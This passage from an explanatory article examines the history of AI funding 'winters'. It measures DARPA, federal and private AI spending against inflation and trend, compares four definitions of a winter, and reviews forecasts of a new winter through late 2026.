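The programme lost 29 percent of its purchasing power before DARPA declined to renew it. A grant whose cash amount stayed the same from 1974 to 1980, the usual dates of the first winter, would have lost 40 percent. British inflation was higher. Retail prices more than doubled between 1973 and 1978, so an unchanged British grant would have lost more than half its value.

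Inflation can also make a stagnant budget appear to grow. ARPA's computing office had $15 million in 1965 and, according to Roland and Shiman, $82 million in 1982. That was growth of about 80 percent in constant dollars, or 3.5 percent a year, compared with 450 percent in nominal dollars. The budget had hit a low point in 1979.

Roland and Shiman also report that Heilmeier kept the office's total budget flat while he was director, from 1975 to 1977. Inflation reduced its value by 11 percent. Basic research fell from about 60 percent of the budget in the early 1970s to about 40 percent later in the decade. If that whole shift had happened in Heilmeier's two years, basic research would have lost 41 percent of its purchasing power. But part of the shift may have been a change in how the office described much the same work. Roberts recalled that after the Mansfield Amendment the office's AI submissions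 to Congress were "written so that the possible impact was emphasized, not the theoretical considerations".

A consumer price index is also an imperfect guide to a laboratory's costs. Salaries tended to rise with prices, but computing became much cheaper. Inflation therefore did more harm to a group that spent mainly on programmers than to one that spent mainly on machines.

### Federal spending during the boom

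The National Research Council gives two totals for the 1980s, one with DARPA's Strategic Computing programme and one without it. The table adds conversions to 1984 dollars. All amounts are in millions.

| Year | With Strategic Computing | In 1984 dollars | Without Strategic Computing | In 1984 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $105.6 | $105.6 | $56.6 | $56.6 |
| 1985 | $157.1 | $151.7 | $94.1 | $90.9 |
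| 1986 | $252.0 | $238.9 | $136.0 | $128.9 |
| 1987 | $257.0 | $235.1 | $165.0 | $150.9 |
| 1988 | $274.0 | $240.7 | $159.0 | $139.6 |

Whether federal AI funding fell in 1988 depends on whether Strategic Computing counts as AI. With the programme included, funding more than doubled in two years and then stayed almost flat after inflation. Without it, funding grew until 1987 and fell by 7 percent in 1988.

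Much of that programme was not AI. The two totals differ by $116 million in 1986 and $115 million in 1988, and Roland and Shiman give the same amounts for the entire Strategic Computing budget in those years, although they also give a higher figure of $132 million for 1988. The larger total therefore seems to include the programme's chips and parallel computers, as well as $12 million that Congress had reserved in 1986 for a computing centre at Syracuse University. The part of Strategic Computing that DARPA labelled AI received only $19.8 million in 1986.

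A narrower count shows a much sharper fall. Roland and Shiman report that the budget for AI and robotics in DARPA's computing office went from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, a drop of about 40 percent after inflation. These figures come from programme reviews, so they reflect planned rather than actual spending. The National Research Council puts DARPA's total AI spending in 1987 at $179.5 million, nearly four times the narrower figure for that year.

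Basic research may have lost even more. In the National Research Council's tables, DARPA's basic AI funding drops from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988. Roland and Shiman write that the basic AI programme then fell by $13 million to $21.8 million, apparently in 1989, which implies about $35 million the year before. The two figures for 1988 are close enough that they may describe the same budget. If they do, DARPA's basic AI funding halved in two years, and fell by 55 percent after inflation.

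Civilian agencies made up for the first part of this loss. Their funding rose by $8.5 million in 1988 while DARPA's basic AI funding fell by $8 million, so the federal total for basic research hardly changed. However, a group that lost a DARPA contract did not necessarily get a new civilian grant.

The series becomes harder to follow after that. Just as DARPA was restoring much of this money, Strategic Computing was absorbed into a multi-agency programme for supercomputers and networks, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Counting the new programme as a continuation would turn a fall in AI spending into a rise, while leaving it out would make the fall look too abrupt. The National Research Council reports that the DARPA budget containing its basic AI research fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, or by 45 percent after inflation. That budget also paid for work on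 microelectronics and software, so funding for AI itself could have fallen by more or less than that.

### Four ways to define a winter

The archived reference article *AI winter* dates the first major winter from 1974 but lists several earlier setbacks separately, including DARPA's frustration with speech research from 1971 and the British cuts of 1973. So 1974 is a rather late starting date even on the conventional account. Stricter definitions change the dates much more.

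The simplest definition of a winter is a fall in the absolute level of AI funding, preferably adjusted for inflation. Applying it requires yearly totals for AI, which the sources above do not give for the 1970s. DARPA's overall funding fell from 1970 to 1976, so its AI funding probably fell too, but AI could have done better or worse than the agency as a whole. After 1987, the definition fits DARPA's AI budget well but not the wider federal total, which was still at its highest level in 1988.

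A second definition requires only that funding fall below its trend. This can include a slowdown in growth that still does harm, for example when universities have trained students for jobs that never appear. But the result depends heavily on the years used to set the trend. Federal AI funding grew too fast from 1984 to 1986 for anyone to reasonably expect that growth to continue. If it had, funding would have reached $540 million in 1988, in 1984 dollars. The actual figure was $241 million, which was a record but 55 percent below trend.

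A winter could also mean a fall in AI's share of computer science, a definition that takes into account the growth of the whole discipline. In the 1970s, AI probably had a growing share of the people but a shrinking share of the money. SIGART's share of the ACM's members rose steeply between 1969 and 1978. But according to Roland and Shiman, the federal government's share of national spending on computer research fell from half in 1965 to 15 percent in 1979, because companies were spending so much more. AI depended mostly on federal money, so to keep its share of all computer research spending, it would have had to more than triple its share of the federal part, which seems unlikely.

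The last definition covers a fall in funding confined to leading laboratories or to one approach. It is the easiest to apply, because contracts and projects have dates even when national totals are missing. It produces several local winters that start and end at different times.

| Definition | 1970s | After 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the absolute level | DARPA as a whole fell from 1970 to 1976, after inflation. AI's own loss is unclear. | DARPA's AI and robotics budget fell by about 40% from 1987 to 1989. The federal AI total had not fallen by 1988. |
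| Fall below trend | About 1968 to 1983 for federal mathematics and computer science, which stood at roughly half of a 5% growth trend by 1982. | From 1987. Federal AI funding was 55% below its 1984–86 trend in 1988. |
| Falling share of computer science | No fall by ACM membership, where AI's share almost quadrupled. A probable fall by money from 1965 to 1979. | A fall within DARPA from 1988, as AI lost money to high-performance computing. |
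| Fall at leading laboratories or in one approach | SRI's robot from 1972, Edinburgh from about 1973 to 1983, neural networks from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s. | Expert systems lost 48% of their DARPA funding from 1988 to 1990. Neural networks grew until the mid-1990s. |

The second winter starts at about the same time under each of these definitions, at least for symbolic AI in the United States. Sales of Lisp machines were already falling in 1987, and DARPA's AI budget followed within a year or two. The end is much less clear. The usual date of 1993 comes in the middle of the decline in DARPA's basic research budget, while Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, describes a slump of two decades. He is looking mainly at AI's standing as a label and a field, which recovered far more slowly than some of the research.

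The first winter has no agreed beginning. A historian who follows Rosenblatt would date it from the mid-1960s, one who follows Shakey would date it from 1972, and one who follows SIGART would find no winter. In Olazaran's chronology, the neural network winter began before the supposed AI winter and lasted through most of the expert systems boom.

### Errors that make a winter look deeper or shallower

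Renaming a research category can make its funding appear to have been cut. In 1989 DARPA drew up a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing. As Roland and Shiman describe, the plan moved "machine intelligence" from its own level of the programme's pyramid diagram to a place under "software". The old heading would be missing from later budgets, although some of the work continued. Counting all of Strategic Computing as AI is the opposite error and inflates the boom. Together the two errors exaggerate the fall from the late 1980s to the early 1990s.

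Patent counts also depend on the search terms. The National Research Council counted American patents that mentioned AI, expert systems, neural networks, intelligent systems, adaptive agents or adaptive systems. The number grew 22 percent a year through the second winter, from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996. Toyota held 60 of these patents and Ford 53, and a phrase as broad as "adaptive systems" may well have picked up ordinary engineering. A narrower search for AI, expert systems and neural networks still found a rise, from fewer than 20 patents in 1988 to more than 120 in 1996. The Council notes, however, that changes in the rules on patenting algorithms contributed to the growth.

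Many search terms also came into use after the work they are meant to find. Researchers adopted "deep learning" widely only after 2006, so a search for it would miss Fukushima's layered networks of 1980 and Rosenblatt's of the early 1960s. A search for "expert system" would miss the first years of DENDRAL. Searches with modern terms therefore undercount early work, which can make the early decades look like a winter and later growth look like a recovery.

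The patent count begins in 1976, two years after the first winter is usually said to have started, so it cannot show whether patents fell at that point. Federal tables leave out company money. Between 1986 and 1988, Symbolics' annual revenue fell by $33 million, while all federal AI funding rose by $22 million. Revenue is not research funding, but it paid many of the people who worked in AI. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the Cyc project received more than $500 million from its industrial consortium. That is about as much as the federal total for AI from 1984 to 1986, so the figure probably includes the consortium's other projects. It still suggests how much money a purely federal series can miss.

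Even historians with special access have worked from incomplete records. DARPA commissioned the study that became Roland and Shiman's book, then withdrew its support before they finished. The agency never gave them the full access to its files that it had promised, and they found better documents in the "garages, attics, and basements" of former employees. They saw no sign of a cover-up, and officials mostly could not understand why historians wanted the papers.

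The choice of interviewees also affects the result. The National Research Council says it based its history of AI largely on published accounts, reports from the major AI centres and interviews with several of their leaders. Those leaders knew the field well, but they had also depended on ARPA's grants. Most veterans of Strategic Computing believed their programme had made a historic contribution, and they wanted Roland and Shiman to write about its technology rather than its politics. Researchers who lose grants tend to make a winter sound more severe, while officials who ran the programmes have reason to emphasise what survived.

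### Forecasts of a new winter, 2018 to 2025

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus warned that excessive hype risked another AI winter. A few months later the researcher Filip Piekniewski predicted one in a blog post called *AI Winter Is Well On Its Way*, arguing that deep learning did not scale well and that self-driving cars would disappoint. He was partly right about the cars, since most companies missed their target dates and Uber gave up its own project in 2020. But he was wrong about scale, because that same year OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with more than 100 times as many weights as its predecessor, and it could do many tasks that the smaller model could not.

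Some of the researchers interviewed for the BBC's *Are we on the cusp of an 'AI winter'?* (January 2020) expected a slower period for the field. Their doubts about existing methods were reasonable, but investment and research both continued to grow.

Private investment in AI fell about 27 percent in 2022, to $91.9 billion, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023*. By the absolute definition, this was a deep winter that lasted one year. But OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the investment boom that followed soon took spending past its earlier peak. Technology companies in general had trouble raising money in 2022 as interest rates rose, so the drop reflected the cost of capital at least as much as any loss of confidence in AI. A useful definition of a winter probably needs a minimum length as well as a minimum depth.

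Later forecasts were more often about markets than about science. In August 2024 Marcus wrote that the collapse of the generative AI bubble might be imminent. Share prices fell sharply that month but recovered within weeks. In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased, and named AI companies' high valuations as one reason. Such a warning can be right even if research never slows. By December 2026, no forecast of a general winter in AI research had come true.

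### The reading in late 2026

Sales of AI chips were still growing quickly in 2026, though more slowly than before. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

This is the opposite of a winter by the absolute definition, but by the trend definition AI has been in one since 2024. If quarterly sales had kept growing sixfold a year, they would have grown 36-fold in two years. They actually grew about sixfold over that time, which left them 83 percent below trend. The result is absurd because, as in 1988, the trend comes from the steepest part of a boom.

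*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it easier for trouble at one company to spread to others. Share prices had recently fallen but still looked "stretched" on some measures, and they depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

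A company can lose a third of its market value without dismissing any researchers, because a fall in its share price reflects what investors think its future profits are worth. The fall starts to affect research if the company can no longer borrow cheaply, orders fewer chips and then has to choose between serving customers and running experiments. Each step takes time, and a company with enough cash can stop the process at any point.

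The late 1980s are only a limited guide to how a financial crash would affect AI research now. When Lisp machine companies lost their customers, government agencies were still paying for much of the research, and total federal AI funding was still rising in 1988. In 2026 the companies that build the largest models also do much of the leading research, so a crash could affect researchers more directly. But those companies would keep the computers they had already bought. Epoch AI estimates in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) that the capacity to run AI agents, across all chips sold to date, more than quadrupled in the year to mid-2026. After a crash, much of that capacity could become cheap to rent, which would help university groups and small companies even as the largest laboratories cut back.
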